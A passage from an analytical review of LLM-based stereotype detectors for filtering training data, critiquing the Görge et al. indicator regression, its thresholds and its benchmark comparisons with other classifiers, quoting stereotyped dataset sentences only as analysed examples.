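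According to Görge and colleagues, the models often judged the sentiment of the whole sentence when they should have judged only the label. The human coding is not entirely clear either. The annotators marked "the respected CEO" as neutral, but "these English gentlemen" is positive in a solved example in the prompt.

The same problem affects other rare answers. Llama 3.3-70B had an F1 of 92.3% for labels that refer to individuals and 85.7% for generic ones, but only 30.8% for subsets. GPT-4 reached 46.2% on subsets. None of the five models scored above 0% on signal words for exceptions, or on recognising that a sentence has no category label. The second failure occurred because nearly all the test sentences had a label, which also means the test can't show how often a model would detect a social group where there is none.

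With a mean of 81% on the nine indicators, Llama 3.3-70B would get all nine right for only about one sentence in seven if its errors were independent. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to occur together when one answer determines the next. The test also doesn't measure whether the models copied out the right label and claim.

Görge and colleagues refined the prompt by trying it on the two Llama models, apparently with the same annotated sentences they used for the test. This may have somewhat inflated the Llama results. They also ran each model only once, to limit costs, and used a temperature of 0.7, which makes the answers vary from run to run.

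These accuracies date from early 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, especially on questions with clear instructions, but anyone who switches to a newer model still has to compare its answers with human ones. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics* (2026), which compares how language models and people judge generic statements, warns against replacing human participants with models without checking the models' judgments, and adds that a model can agree with people without reasoning as they do.

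### From answers to a number

The answers already describe how a sentence is worded, but they don't show whether one combination suggests a stronger stereotype than another. For that, Görge and colleagues used linear regression, which finds the weighted sum that best predicts a known number. The number here is the human ranking score, which Liu derived from people's comparisons of sentences. They used 98 of their annotated sentences and fitted this equation:

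predicted score = β₀ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + … + βₙAₙ

Each *A* is an indicator, each β is its weight, and β₀ is a constant. The answers are words, so they first have to be converted into numbers. Görge and colleagues gave each possible answer its own variable, which is 1 if the answer applies and 0 if it doesn't. A label for a whole group becomes (1, 0, 0), a subset (0, 1, 0) and an individual (0, 0, 1). Coding an individual as 1, a subset as 2 and a whole group as 3 would be arbitrary, because nobody knows whether the steps are equal. With separate variables, the regression can fit a separate weight for each answer, and the score is the constant plus the weights of the answers that apply.

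Two pairs of indicators were merged before the final equation was fitted, because a regression can't separate the effects of two features that almost always occur together. A generic target nearly always comes with a generic label, and an enduring characteristic usually comes with abstract wording.

The finished indicator score has a second rule:

- if the sentence has no category label, the score is 0;
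- otherwise, it is the number that the equation predicts.

Görge and colleagues found that the generality of the label had the strongest influence, followed by its connotation and then by the merged indicator for content. They also printed the scores of 26 annotated sentences. Subtracting the scores of sentences that differ in a single respect shows what that difference is worth:

- a whole group instead of an individual adds 0.060;
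- leaving out an explanation adds 0.055;
- an enduring characteristic instead of behaviour in one situation adds 0.038;
- a noun instead of a name, pronoun or adjective adds 0.015;
- abstract instead of concrete wording, for an enduring characteristic, adds 0.001.

"My mom spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving" scores 0.530. It uses a noun for one person, describes behaviour in one situation, has concrete wording and gives no explanation. Changing the behaviour to an enduring characteristic raises the score to 0.568, making the wording abstract as well raises it to 0.569, and also replacing the individual with a whole group raises it to 0.629. "Young women are usually too emotional to make a decision!" has this last combination of features, so it also scores 0.629. "Women don't know how to drive" has the same score because the equation has no term for what women supposedly can't do.

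The weights also determine how much each of the model's mistakes matters. The models struggled to tell abstract from concrete wording, but an error there barely changes the score of a sentence about an enduring characteristic. Errors about connotation are more serious, because connotation has the second-strongest influence on the score and Llama was worse at judging it than a program that always outputs "neutral". Its exact weight can't be calculated from the 26 printed sentences, because they all have neutral labels. The most damaging mistake is to overlook a label, which turns a score of 0.629 into 0.

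On average, the scores calculated from Llama's answers differed by 0.03 from those calculated from the annotators' answers. Görge and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model captures the most important indicators. The result looks less impressive given that the 26 printed scores run only from 0.498 to 0.629, so an error of 0.03 is almost a quarter of their range.

Some of the weights are probably based on very few sentences. In one example, a speaker claims that "most black kids" don't get the best education. The annotators marked the target as generic and the label as a subset, and they recorded an explanation. The sentence scores 0.600. If the label were the whole group and the other answers stayed the same, the score would be 0.574. The equation therefore gives a claim about most of a group a higher stereotype score than the same claim about all of it, which contradicts the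 theory. Most likely, this combination of answers was so rare that the regression reproduced the high human ranking of one or two sentences.

### Why the signal words had to go

Görge and colleagues dropped the signal words because the regression gave words such as "always" and "usually" a negative weight. They suspected their sample contained too few of these words.

The category itself may also be a problem, because it gives "usually" and "always" the same value, "typical". "Usually" implies that most young women are emotional but some are not. "Young women are too emotional to make a decision!" doesn't mention exceptions, so readers who notice the difference could reasonably consider the version with "usually" milder. "Always" rules out exceptions, so it could have the opposite effect. A larger sample wouldn't solve this unless researchers separated the two kinds of word.

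After removing the signal words, Görge and colleagues reported that all the remaining weights agree with the SCSC framework, and called this strong confirmation of their approach. The agreement is weaker evidence than that, because they had just removed the indicator that disagreed. The higher weights for generic labels and enduring characteristics are still some evidence, because they match what Beukeboom and Burgers would expect and were not built into the regression.

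### A score learned only from stereotypes

The equation was fitted only to sentences from the stereotypical half of CrowS-Pairs. The regression therefore learned how strong stereotypes differ from weaker ones, but its training data included no harmless sentences about a woman or a Black man. This was enough for the February paper, which only scored known stereotypes.

Applying the equation to ordinary sentences shows the limitation. The prompt counts pronouns as category labels, so "She went home" has a label that refers to an individual, and it describes one act in concrete terms without an explanation. Its score would be 0.514, the same as the printed score of "Rajeev will fix it, he's an excellent electrical engineer", which draws on a familiar stereotype of Indians. "Women drove home in the rain" would score 0.590 if the model took "Women" as generic, higher than the sentence about the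 mother at Thanksgiving.

The constant explains much of this. When its inputs carry little information, a regression predicts close to the average score of its training sentences, and these were all stereotypes. A sentence with a label but no other sign of a stereotype therefore starts at about 0.5, while a sentence without a label gets 0. This gap is far larger than any difference the wording can make. A user who read the score as a probability would wrongly conclude that "She went home" has an even chance of being a stereotype.

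Görge and colleagues proposed a separate step that first looks for possible stereotypes, which the score then ranks. Adding harmless sentences labeled 0 to the training data and refitting the equation would require the weights to separate stereotypes from other sentences as well as rank them. No set of weights could separate the two reliably, because a generic statement such as "Christians celebrate Easter" gets nearly the same answers as a stereotype.

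### The two-step version

The December 2025 pipeline applies this idea in two steps. First, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model that is relatively cheap to run, flags each sentence that mentions a group and might contain a stereotype. Llama 3.3-70B then answers the questions about wording for the flagged sentences only. The table summarises the changes.

| | February 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before scoring | Check for a category label | Word lists, then a yes-or-no decision |
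| Sensitive attributes in the prompt | Race and gender | Race, gender, age and religion |
| Questions in the scoring prompt | 11 | 10 |
| Explanation | In the score | Removed |
| Signal words | In the prompt, not in the score | Removed |
| Sentiment of the behaviour or trait | Not included | In the score |
| Sentences for the regression | 98 | 142 |
| Scale of the human scores | About 0.35 to 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
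| Removal threshold | None | Between 0.626 and 0.69 |

The sentence about young women appears again as a solved example for the first step, now preceded by "She cried a lot, and didn't know what to do." The model finds the category label, copies it out, and decides whether the sentence reflects a belief about the group or a factual statement. It then copies out the claim and decides whether it concerns the group's probable behaviour, features or traits. For this sentence those answers are all positive, so the sixth and last answer, on whether the sentence contains a stereotype, is "yes". Görge and colleagues instruct the model to take the claim from the sentence itself, not from the context, and set the temperature to 0 for this step to keep its answers stable.

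The first step saves a lot of computing time. The larger model had to process only 36,681 of the sentences that the word lists selected from Small Heap, or about one in fifteen. Görge and colleagues designed the first step to find as many stereotypes as possible, even if it also raises false alarms, because the second step can remove false alarms but can't recover stereotypes that the first step missed.

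It is less clear that they gave the small model the easier task. They chose the large model for the second step because the February tests had shown that small models were bad at coding the indicators. But deciding whether a claim is a belief or a fact requires some knowledge of the world, while answering a question about nouns requires only grammar. The first step also brings back the direct question that the indicators were meant to replace. The five questions before it make the model's decision easier to trace, but the model still has to answer the direct question.

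People also find it difficult to judge whether a stereotype is present. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) had native speakers annotate 496 hateful messages in English, Spanish and Italian. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In English, annotators reached 0.92 on how far a stereotype generalises, but only 0.54 on whether one is present. The gap was smaller in Spanish (0.81 against 0.68) and Italian (0.77 against 0.55).

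The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Annotators judged the generalisation only in messages where they had already identified a stereotype, which removes many doubtful cases. Nearly all the messages also contained a stereotype, and when one label is that common, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance can be low even if people rarely disagree. Still, the result supports asking about wording wherever possible, and suggests that the first step is the less dependable part of the pipeline.

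In the second step, the model has to find the category label again, even though the word lists have already found one. Görge and colleagues considered giving the model the listed word but decided that this would lose information. A list might supply only "woman" where the sentence says "young woman", or miss the "these" in "these men", which narrows the label from all men to some of them. Finding the label again therefore improves the model's answers about how general it is.

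### Sentiment in, explanation out

Görge and colleagues added the sentiment indicator to bring the score closer to human rankings, which depend partly on how harmful a claim seems. "Too emotional to make a decision" would presumably count as negative. The indicator makes it possible to distinguish "Women don't know how to drive" from "Men get hungry when they work hard", which the February equation could not do.

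Adding sentiment has a drawback, which Görge and colleagues recognised when they first suggested it in February. Judging sentiment goes beyond a purely linguistic assessment, so the model's own biases may influence its answer. A model might, for example, judge "ambitious" more favourably in a sentence about men than in one about women.

The score could also count sentiment twice. The February tests showed that models tend to let a sentence's tone affect how they judge the label. If they still do, a negative trait may lead the model to mark both the trait and the label as negative, and the score would count this as two signs of a stereotype. The examples in the new prompt don't fully prevent this. One of them describes "those old colored women" as a neutral label, although many readers would find the wording derogatory.

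Görge and colleagues did not say why they removed the indicator for explanations. It had been worth 0.055 in February, nearly as much as the difference between an individual and a whole group, so removing it was a substantial change. The change was probably an improvement, because Llama 3.3-70B had an F1 of only 63.6% for sentences that contain an explanation, and the scheme couldn't properly separate an explanation that excuses a person from one that blames the group's nature.

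To fit the new equation, they annotated more sentences about race and gender and added some about religion. They don't mention adding any about age, but the pipeline scores sentences about old and young people with the same weights. This assumes that wording has the same effect whichever group a stereotype is about. The theory partly supports this assumption, since experiments on generics used invented groups, but it covers only the direction of the effects, not the exact weights.

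### Turning the score into a decision

The human ranking scores had filled only the middle of the old scale, so Görge and colleagues stretched them before fitting the new equation:

new score = (old score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest old score is about 0.35 and the highest is about 0.7, so rescaling turns a score of 0.55 into roughly 0.57 and one of 0.65 into roughly 0.86. The sentences stay in the same order, but the distances between their scores nearly triple. An error of 0.03 on the old scale would be almost 0.09 on the new one, so users can't compare errors from the two papers directly.

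In the last step, the pipeline marks a sentence for removal if its score is above a threshold. Sentences with lower scores stay in the corpus, even though the first step flagged them as possible stereotypes. Since Liu's comparisons only rank sentences, Görge and colleagues tested different thresholds on sentences that people had labelled. The best threshold was 0.69 on their mixed sample from Small Heap and 0.63 on a sample about age. For the full corpus they used 0.626.

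Those thresholds apply only to the December scale. If the equation had otherwise stayed the same, 0.63 would correspond to about 0.57 on the February scale, and 0.69 to about 0.59. The sentence about young women scored 0.629 on the February scale, well above both converted thresholds. Someone who applied the December threshold of 0.63 to February scores would have kept that sentence in the corpus, along with "Women don't know how to drive".

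## How closely do the detectors match human labels?

Görge and colleagues tested the indicator score by comparing it with the score Liu's ranking gives each benchmark sentence. They used the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the two scores. The error was 0.05 when people coded the indicators and 0.06 when Llama 3.3-70B coded the same sentences. It was 0.07 on 483 other CrowS-Pairs sentences about race or gender, which Llama also coded.

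### Is an error of 0.05 small?

The error would be small if the human scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, but nearly all of them lie between 0.35 and 0.70. Someone who always answered 0.525 without reading the sentences would rarely be off by more than 0.175. The score therefore can't count as agreeing with people unless it is more accurate than a constant guess.

Görge and colleagues didn't publish the error of such a guess, but they printed both scores for 26 of their annotated sentences, which is enough for a rough check:

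| Method, on the 26 printed sentences | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Always guess their average human score, 0.563 | 0.081 |
| Indicator score, from human coding | 0.069 |

Knowing how a sentence is worded reduces the error by about a seventh. The indicator score has a correlation of 0.54 with the human score, so it accounts for about 29% of the variation in the human scores (0.54 squared).

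These 26 sentences may not be representative. Görge and colleagues printed them as examples, and the score's error on them is higher than the 0.05 they report overall, so agreement may be better in the full sample. But the sentences also come from the sample they used to fit the equation, which should make the score look slightly more accurate than it would on new sentences. With so few sentences, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

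Noise in the human ranking explains only part of the gap. Liu's split-half test implies a reliability of about 0.84, so even a perfect measure of what the two annotators had in mind would correlate with their ranking at about 0.92, the square root of 0.84.

Most of the remaining error probably comes from the sentences' content. The February equation gives a score of exactly 0.629 to seven sentences printed by Görge and colleagues, but the human scores for those sentences run from 0.43 ("Blacks are never feeling scared to move") to 0.68 ("Black people will steal anything"). That spread is about 70% of the range that human scores normally cover. The error was also larger for sentences about individuals (0.07) than for sentences about whole groups (0.05). The equation gives sentences about individuals low scores, while people sometimes recognise a strong stereotype behind a remark about one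 person.

A closer match to the human ranking wouldn't always be an improvement, though. Liu's annotators ranked "All Black people are thugs, you shouldn't trust them" (0.54) below "Blacks don't get into nature very much" (0.61). Görge and colleagues could find no intuitive explanation for results like this.

### An easy benchmark

A filter needs a yes or a no, so in December Görge and colleagues tested how often their detector's decisions matched human labels. They compared it with three publicly available tools:

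- ALBERT-V2 is a small language model that King and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024 as part of HEARTS, a framework for stereotype detection. It learned from sentences in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two other collections, and it classifies a sentence as a stereotype or not.
- Llama Guard 3 is a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta fine-tuned to sort text into categories of safety risk.
- Perspective API estimates how likely people are to perceive a comment as an attack on someone's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its developers trained it on forum comments. Görge and colleagues turned the estimate into a decision by choosing the threshold that worked best on each test set.

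The first test used the cleaned StereoSet sentences.

| Detector | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer, first step only | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| Fraunhofer, both steps | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| ALBERT-V2 | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.25 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.5% | 60.7% |

ALBERT-V2 had an advantage on this test because its training data included StereoSet, possibly including some of the test sentences. A general model using the Fraunhofer prompt matched it without such training, which is a good result for the prompt. But the negatives were probably StereoSet's "unrelated" sentences, so the test gives little evidence of how the detectors handle harmless sentences that describe a group.

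The indicator score contributed nothing on this benchmark. The best threshold was 0, and any stricter cut-off would have made the result worse. At 0, the second step can discard a sentence only if Llama finds no category label in it.

The accuracy of 93.4% also doesn't fit the 237 sentences Görge and colleagues report, since 221 correct answers would be 93.2% and 222 would be 93.7%. They must have scored a different number of sentences, which makes it even less clear which part of StereoSet they used.

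### The web sample in whole sentences

On the 134 sentences from Small Heap, accuracy was 68.7% for the first step alone and 79.9% with the indicator score added. Görge and colleagues also report a precision of 71.3% and a recall of 72.8% for the full method, both averaged over the two classes, like macro-F1. These averages combine the detector's performance on stereotypes with its much better performance on the other sentences, so the recall figure doesn't mean that the detector finds 73% of the stereotypes.

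The underlying counts can be worked out. An accuracy of 68.7% means 92 correct answers out of 134. Suppose that 30 of the sentences were stereotypes, and that the first step found 26 of them and correctly passed over 66 of the other 104. That makes 92. Recall is then 86.7% for the stereotypes and 63.5% for the rest, and the average is 75.1%, exactly as printed. The same reasoning reproduces every printed figure for all five detectors:

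| Detector | Stereotypes found (of 30) | False alarms (of 104) | Precision for stereotypes | F1 for stereotypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer, first step only | 26 | 38 | 41% | 0.55 | 68.7% |
| Fraunhofer, both steps, threshold 0.69 | 18 | 15 | 55% | 0.57 | 79.9% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.30 | 24 | 38 | 39% | 0.52 | 67.2% |
| ALBERT-V2 | 23 | 49 | 32% | 0.45 | 58.2% |
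| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 20 | 29% | 0.28 | 68.7% |
| Always answering "no" | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 77.6% |

The appendix implies 31 stereotypes, but the printed results for the Fraunhofer detector are impossible with that number. Perhaps somebody changed one label between the annotation and the test. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

The full method finds 60% of the stereotypes, and a little over half of the sentences it flags are stereotypes. It classifies only three more sentences correctly than a program that always answers "no", but its macro-F1 is 0.72, while that program's would be only 0.44. Accuracy is just as misleading for comparing Llama Guard 3 with the first Fraunhofer step. Their accuracy is the same, although Llama Guard 3 found 8 stereotypes and the Fraunhofer step found 26.

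The first step flagged 64 sentences, and the indicator score then rejected 31 of them, of which 23 were false alarms and 8 were stereotypes. Rejecting 31 flagged sentences at random would have removed about 13 stereotypes on average and still raised accuracy to about 73%, because most of the flags were wrong. The score therefore carries some information about what people consider a stereotype, but it kept only about five more stereotypes than random rejection would have, and F1 for stereotypes rose only from 0.55 to 0.57.

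Even this modest gain is probably an overestimate. Görge and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.69 because it gave the best result on these same 134 sentences, so it partly fits chance features of the sample. Perspective API had the same advantage. They could have avoided this by choosing the threshold on one set of sentences and testing it on another. For the full corpus they used a threshold of 0.626, but they published no result for it on the web sample. At that lower threshold, the method would find 18 to 26 of the sample's stereotypes, with 15 to 38 false alarms.

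The sample is also small, so a detector that finds 18 of 30 stereotypes could have a true recall between about 42% and 75% on sentences of this kind. Its precision is about as uncertain.

Perspective API did surprisingly well for a tool built to recognise attacks. It raised as many false alarms as the first Fraunhofer step and found only two fewer stereotypes. Görge and colleagues attribute its low threshold of 0.30 to the harmless-sounding stereotypes in the sample. At that threshold, the tool flags many comments that it scores as unlikely to be attacks, and it may be responding partly to the mere mention of a group.

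The comparison also slightly favours Perspective API because, unlike the other detectors' outputs, its outputs were not used to select the sentences. The four models used for selection disagreed on 90 of the 140 selected sentences, so at least one of them had to be wrong on each of those 90, whereas no sentence was chosen for being difficult for Perspective API.

### A second test on sentences about age

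The other human check used the 150 sentences about age that the first step had flagged, which is closer to how a corpus builder would use the detector. The best threshold here was 0.63, with a macro-F1 of 60.1%, a recall of 64.5% and a precision of 62%.

It is unclear whether this precision is again an average over the two classes, and it makes a considerable difference:

| If the printed precision and recall are ... | Stereotypes among all 150 flagged sentences | Stereotypes among those above the threshold |
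|---|---|---|
| averages over both classes | about 30% | about 40% |
| figures for stereotypes only | about 53% | 62% |

The first reading is more likely because it matches how Görge and colleagues calculated the other results. Under either reading, the score raises the share of real stereotypes by roughly ten percentage points. This is some evidence that the weights work for new groups, because Görge and colleagues apparently fitted the equation without any sentences about age. But they again chose the threshold using the test sentences.

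They describe 0.63 as close to the earlier 0.69, but the difference may matter more than it seems. All sentences with the same answers have the same score, so a small change in the threshold can admit or exclude a whole group of sentences at once.

### From a selected sample to a whole corpus

In the web sample, 22% of the sentences were stereotypes because Görge and colleagues looked for disputed cases. Stereotypes are much rarer in ordinary text, which lowers precision. To estimate precision in a corpus, researchers usually assume the same recall and false alarm rate and change only the share of stereotypes.

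That assumption fails here because the harmless sentences in the sample were evidently much harder to classify than typical ones, as one would expect of sentences on which four models had disagreed. The full method wrongly flagged 15 of the 104 harmless sentences in the sample, or 14%. At that rate, it would have flagged about 14% of the sentences in Small Heap that mention a group, but it flagged only 2.8% (15,645 of 555,767), even with a lower threshold.

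So the sample gives too gloomy a picture of false alarms and too generous a picture of how common stereotypes are. To see what these two errors do together, take 100,000 sentences that mention a group. Suppose the detector flags 2,800 of them, the rate in Small Heap, and finds 60% of the stereotypes, as in the web sample. Its precision then depends on how many stereotypes there are:

| Stereotypes in 100,000 sentences | Found | False alarms | Precision |
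|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 2,500 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 2,200 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 43% |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 64% |

A precision of 55%, as in the web sample, is possible but would require about 2,600 stereotypes in 100,000 sentences. The published test results alone aren't enough to tell which row is closest to the truth. The test on age gives the best hint because it uses sentences that the detector flagged in the corpus. If Görge and colleagues drew those 150 sentences at random, which they don't state, precision for age would be around 40% or 60%, depending on the reading. Precision could easily be different for gender, which accounts for most of the flagged sentences.

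Labeling random samples would settle much of this. To estimate precision to within about six percentage points, people would need to label perhaps 300 random sentences from the 15,645 that the full method flagged, which would take a few days at most.

Recall is harder to measure because the missed stereotypes are scattered among the 540,000 sentences that the method did not flag. Suppose people label a random 1,000 of these and find five stereotypes. That suggests about 2,700 missed stereotypes, but with only five cases the true number could be from about 900 to 6,300. If 40% of the flagged sentences are real stereotypes, recall would be between 50% and 88%. A narrower estimate would take several thousand labels, nearly all for sentences without stereotypes. This explains why Görge and colleagues preferred to select their sentences rather than sample them at random.

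If they published how many of the original 10,000 random sentences were flagged by no model, by one, and so on, anyone could weight the existing labels to represent the corpus rather than a collection of hard cases. Suppose no model flagged 9,000 of the sentences. Each of the 30 labelled sentences from that group would then represent 300 sentences, while each of the 20 sentences flagged by all four models would represent only itself. Estimates from the weighted labels would be rough, since a single stereotype among those 30 would count as 300.

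### Classifiers trained on labelled sentences

Researchers who train language models to recognise stereotypes, which the Fraunhofer method doesn't do, report much higher scores, at least on their own data. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, built the StereoDetect benchmark and trained several models on it. They rewrote sentences from StereoSet as direct claims about a group and took claims about LGBTQ+ people from WinoQueer. They also added facts about groups from Wikipedia and false versions of those facts written by GPT-4o, because a useful detector must not flag neutral statements.

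Their test set has 1,850 sentences with five possible labels: stereotype, anti-stereotype, bias, neutral with a group and neutral without one. These are some of the results for the stereotype label:

| Model | Preparation | F1 for stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuned on StereoDetect | 0.90 |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned on StereoDetect | 0.81 |
| BERT-large | Fine-tuned on StereoDetect | 0.58 |
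| Gemma 2 9B | Prompt with six examples | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompt without examples | 0.55 |
| HEARTS classifier | Fine-tuned on EMGSD | 0.50 |
| MGSD classifier | Fine-tuned on MGSD | 0.43 |

MGSD is a collection of about 52,000 examples from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and EMGSD extends it with sentences about LGBTQ+ people and nationalities. The classifiers that other researchers had trained on these collections did badly here. Shejole and Bhattacharyya report that the HEARTS classifier labels "Humans eat food" as a stereotype.

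StereoDetect takes the gap between its model and the older classifiers as proof that well-curated data matter, but concedes that its model was trained on the same kind of sentences as the test. That is a large advantage, and the different labels probably contribute to the gap too. StereoDetect labels a sentence a "stereotype" if it makes a claim about a whole group, and "bias" if it applies such a claim to particular people. The test set contains almost as many sentences labelled "bias" (372) as stereotypes (376). MGSD and EMGSD don't make this distinction, so the older classifiers lose points for answers that would be correct under the labels they were trained on.

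The HEARTS classifier, the same ALBERT-V2 model that Görge and colleagues tested, scored much lower on text from outside its training data. Its macro-F1 was 0.91 on StereoSet, which it had trained on, but its F1 was 0.45 on stereotypes in web text and 0.50 on StereoDetect. There is no obvious reason why the StereoDetect model would avoid a similar drop. The published comparison uses only StereoDetect's own test sentences, and Görge and colleagues didn't include the model in their web test.

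Shejole and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that a trained classifier also can't be expected to recognise a stereotype about a group that its training data never mention. They propose that a detector should identify the group first and give no answer if that group is unfamiliar. The indicator score doesn't depend on the group in this way, although the first Fraunhofer step still relies on what Qwen learned about the group in training.

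### Language models in a 2026 competition

GSI:detect, a competition on gender stereotypes in Italian, provides results for more recent language models. It was part of EVALITA 2026, a series of language-technology tests. Greco, La Quatra and colleagues (2026) describe the task and their own entries in *StereoBusters at GSI:detect*.

The organisers collected 1,010 short texts from social media and websites and kept 810 of them for the final test. Four annotators decided separately whether each text contained a gender stereotype. The organisers kept the disagreements, so a text that two of the four considered stereotypical has a value of 0.5, and a detector has to predict that value. They ranked the entries by

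score = 1 / (1 + mean squared error / variance of the human values).

A perfect detector would score 1. One that always guessed the average human value would score 0.5, because its mean squared error would equal the variance of the human values. A score of 0.5 is therefore a baseline, which the error figures for the indicator score lack.

| System | No examples in the prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
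| GPT-5 | 0.700 | 0.685 |
| Llama 3.3-70B with the annotation guidelines | 0.626 | not entered |
| Gemma 3 27B with the annotation guidelines | not entered | 0.645 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, best entry | 0.621 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 nano, organisers' best baseline | 0.609 | not entered |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.498 | not applicable |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best entry | 0.329 | 0.587 |

The Llama and Gemma entries in the table are from Greco and colleagues, who came second in both settings. Their text in one place attributes the 0.626 to a smaller Gemma model, but the official leaderboard lists Llama. GPT-5's 0.700 means its squared error was 43% of the variance, so it accounted for a little over half of the differences between texts. Llama accounted for about 40%.

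Detectors can't be expected to score 1 on such data. If the population would be evenly divided on a text, four annotators may easily split three to one by chance, and no detector could predict in which direction. GPT-5's successors may score higher than it did.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. All the entries that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples did much worse than a program that always answered 0.5, but the same model did better than that program when the prompt included examples. Greco and colleagues got their best results by giving the model the definitions and examples from the annotators' own guidelines. This supports one part of the Fraunhofer approach, telling the model in detail what to look for.

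Greco and colleagues also tried to imitate each of the four annotators by finding the combination of model and prompt that agreed best with that person on the 200 practice texts. The agreement was moderate, with a kappa between 0.50 and 0.57. They then combined the four imitations into a panel and averaged their answers. One such panel tied for the best result without examples on the practice texts, but on the final test the panels scored only 0.57, well behind a single model that estimated the value directly. Greco and colleagues suspect that they had fitted the panels too closely to the practice texts. The Fraunhofer thresholds carry the same risk, and Görge and colleagues had no separate test to check for it.

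For a rough comparison, we can apply the competition's formula to the 26 sentences from the February paper. The indicator score gets 0.57, between the constant guess and the better language models. This doesn't rank the methods, because the 26 sentences are in English and all contain stereotypes, the human values come from a ranking by two people, and the equation had an advantage from being fitted to sentences from the same sample.

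The competition weakens one argument for the indicators. Görge and colleagues turned to them partly because language models had done badly when researchers asked them directly whether a sentence was a stereotype. GPT-5 and even the open Llama 3.3-70B, the model that codes the indicators in the Fraunhofer pipeline, now give useful answers to much the same question. Researchers could test whether the questions about wording make those answers more accurate by running both methods on the same randomly chosen sentences.

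## Which sentences are misjudged, and what follows when a corpus is filtered?

Görge and colleagues ran their December detector on Small Heap and published seven of the sentences it flagged, with their verdict on each. All seven scored above the 0.626 threshold, so the pipeline deletes them. The table shows shortened versions.

| Sentence from Small Heap | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "mention muslim and one is automatically led to think of bad, terrorist ..." | 0.99 | Stereotype |
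| A quoted remark, marked as a translation, about God and Jewish noses | 0.99 | Stereotype |
| "men are only interested in sex ..." | 0.86 | Stereotype |
| A comment that "the italian female stereotype of a mother cooking pasta" was typical of its time | 0.72 | Stereotype |
| "this group, she said, included 'racist, sexist, homophobic, xenophobic, islamophobic' people" | 0.99 | False alarm |
| "he's a muslim somali immigrant" | 0.723 | False alarm |
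| A study found that "women paired with mhc-similar men are less sexually satisfied" and likelier to cheat | 0.72 | False alarm |

A stricter threshold would not fix these errors. Filtering at 0.75 would keep two of the wrongly flagged sentences, but it would also keep the sentence about pasta and still delete the complaint about racists.

### Errors a better model could avoid

The complaint about racists is a report of prejudice. The woman describes people by their attitudes, not by their gender, race, age or religion, so the sentence has no category label for the people she means. The sentence probably reached the language models only because "she" is on the gender list. Llama seems to have treated "this group" or "people" as a label. It may also have counted the hostile words twice, as the connotation of the label and as the sentiment of the description, which would help explain a score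 so close to 1. A stronger model should not treat calling someone a racist as a claim about a race.

"He's a muslim somali immigrant" gives a man's religion, origin and immigration status, but attributes no trait or behaviour to him or to anyone else. According to Görge and colleagues, even the lowest threshold removes false alarms in which a sentence describes no trait or behaviour. Llama therefore presumably classified being a Muslim Somali immigrant as an enduring characteristic. A model that distinguished the label from a claim would find no claim here. Researchers could also test whether the particular group affected the score by changing the sentence to "He's a Lutheran Swedish immigrant" and scoring it again. Since only the group changes, a lower score would point to a bias in the model.

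The scoring scheme, as well as the model, contributes to errors on negated stereotypes. Görge and colleagues list these sentences as a difficulty but give no example. One would be "Muslims are not violent". The correct answers for this sentence are that the label is a noun for a whole group and that the predicate is abstract and describes something lasting. The same answers are correct for "Muslims are violent", so both sentences would score 0.629 under the February equation. The December version adds sentiment, which separates the two only if the model takes the "not" into account. Even then, the denial still gets points for generality and abstraction. The scheme would need another question, on whether the writer affirms or denies the claim.

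### Errors that come from the design

The sentence about the research finding could get a high score even if Llama answered every question about it correctly, because it uses a noun for a category of women and attributes something lasting and unflattering to them. (MHC refers to a group of immune-system genes.) No indicator records that the claim comes from a study. The check for beliefs and facts in the first step should catch such cases, but Qwen would have to determine whether the finding is sound, and a news report of one study provides little evidence of that. It is debatable whether a detector should ignore the sentence, since popular accounts of single studies can also spread a stereotype.

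Quoted stereotypes raise a similar problem, which the published examples of correct detections illustrate better than the published errors. Of the four sentences that Görge and colleagues count as correct detections, only the one about men and sex appears to state a stereotype in the writer's own voice. The sentence about Muslims describes an association that people make, quite possibly to criticise it. The remark about Jewish noses is one person's translation of another's words, and the sentence about pasta discusses a stereotype by name. These three are correct detections only under the team's rule that a sentence quoting a stereotype counts as containing one.

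An argument in *Detecting Gender Discrimination on Actor Level Using Linguistic Discourse Analysis* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2024) supports the rule. People in a group may use words among themselves that would be offensive from an outsider, and old texts follow the norms of their time. But a model is trained without information about who wrote a text or for whom, so Urchs and colleagues recommend judging all training text as if an outsider had written it today. This is convincing for a reclaimed slur if the text doesn't show who is speaking. It is less convincing for a quotation in an article, because the sentences around it remain in the training data and a model can learn from them that the writer disagrees.

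Deleting single sentences can even damage that context, because the pipeline removes the flagged sentence and joins up the rest of the document. For example, if an article quotes the claim that men have no interest in raising children and continues, "That is nonsense, and the surveys show it," the filter may delete the claim and leave the reply with nothing to refer to.

### Why implicit stereotypes escape the indicators

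Besides wrongly flagging some sentences, the detector misses others whose stereotypes are implicit, meaning that a reader must infer them. Schmeisser-Nieto, Nofre and Taulé (2022), in *Criteria for the Annotation of Implicit Stereotypes*, studied 1,911 sentences from Spanish readers' comments on three news articles about immigration. They found stereotypes in 426 sentences and classified 296 of those (69.5%) as implicit.

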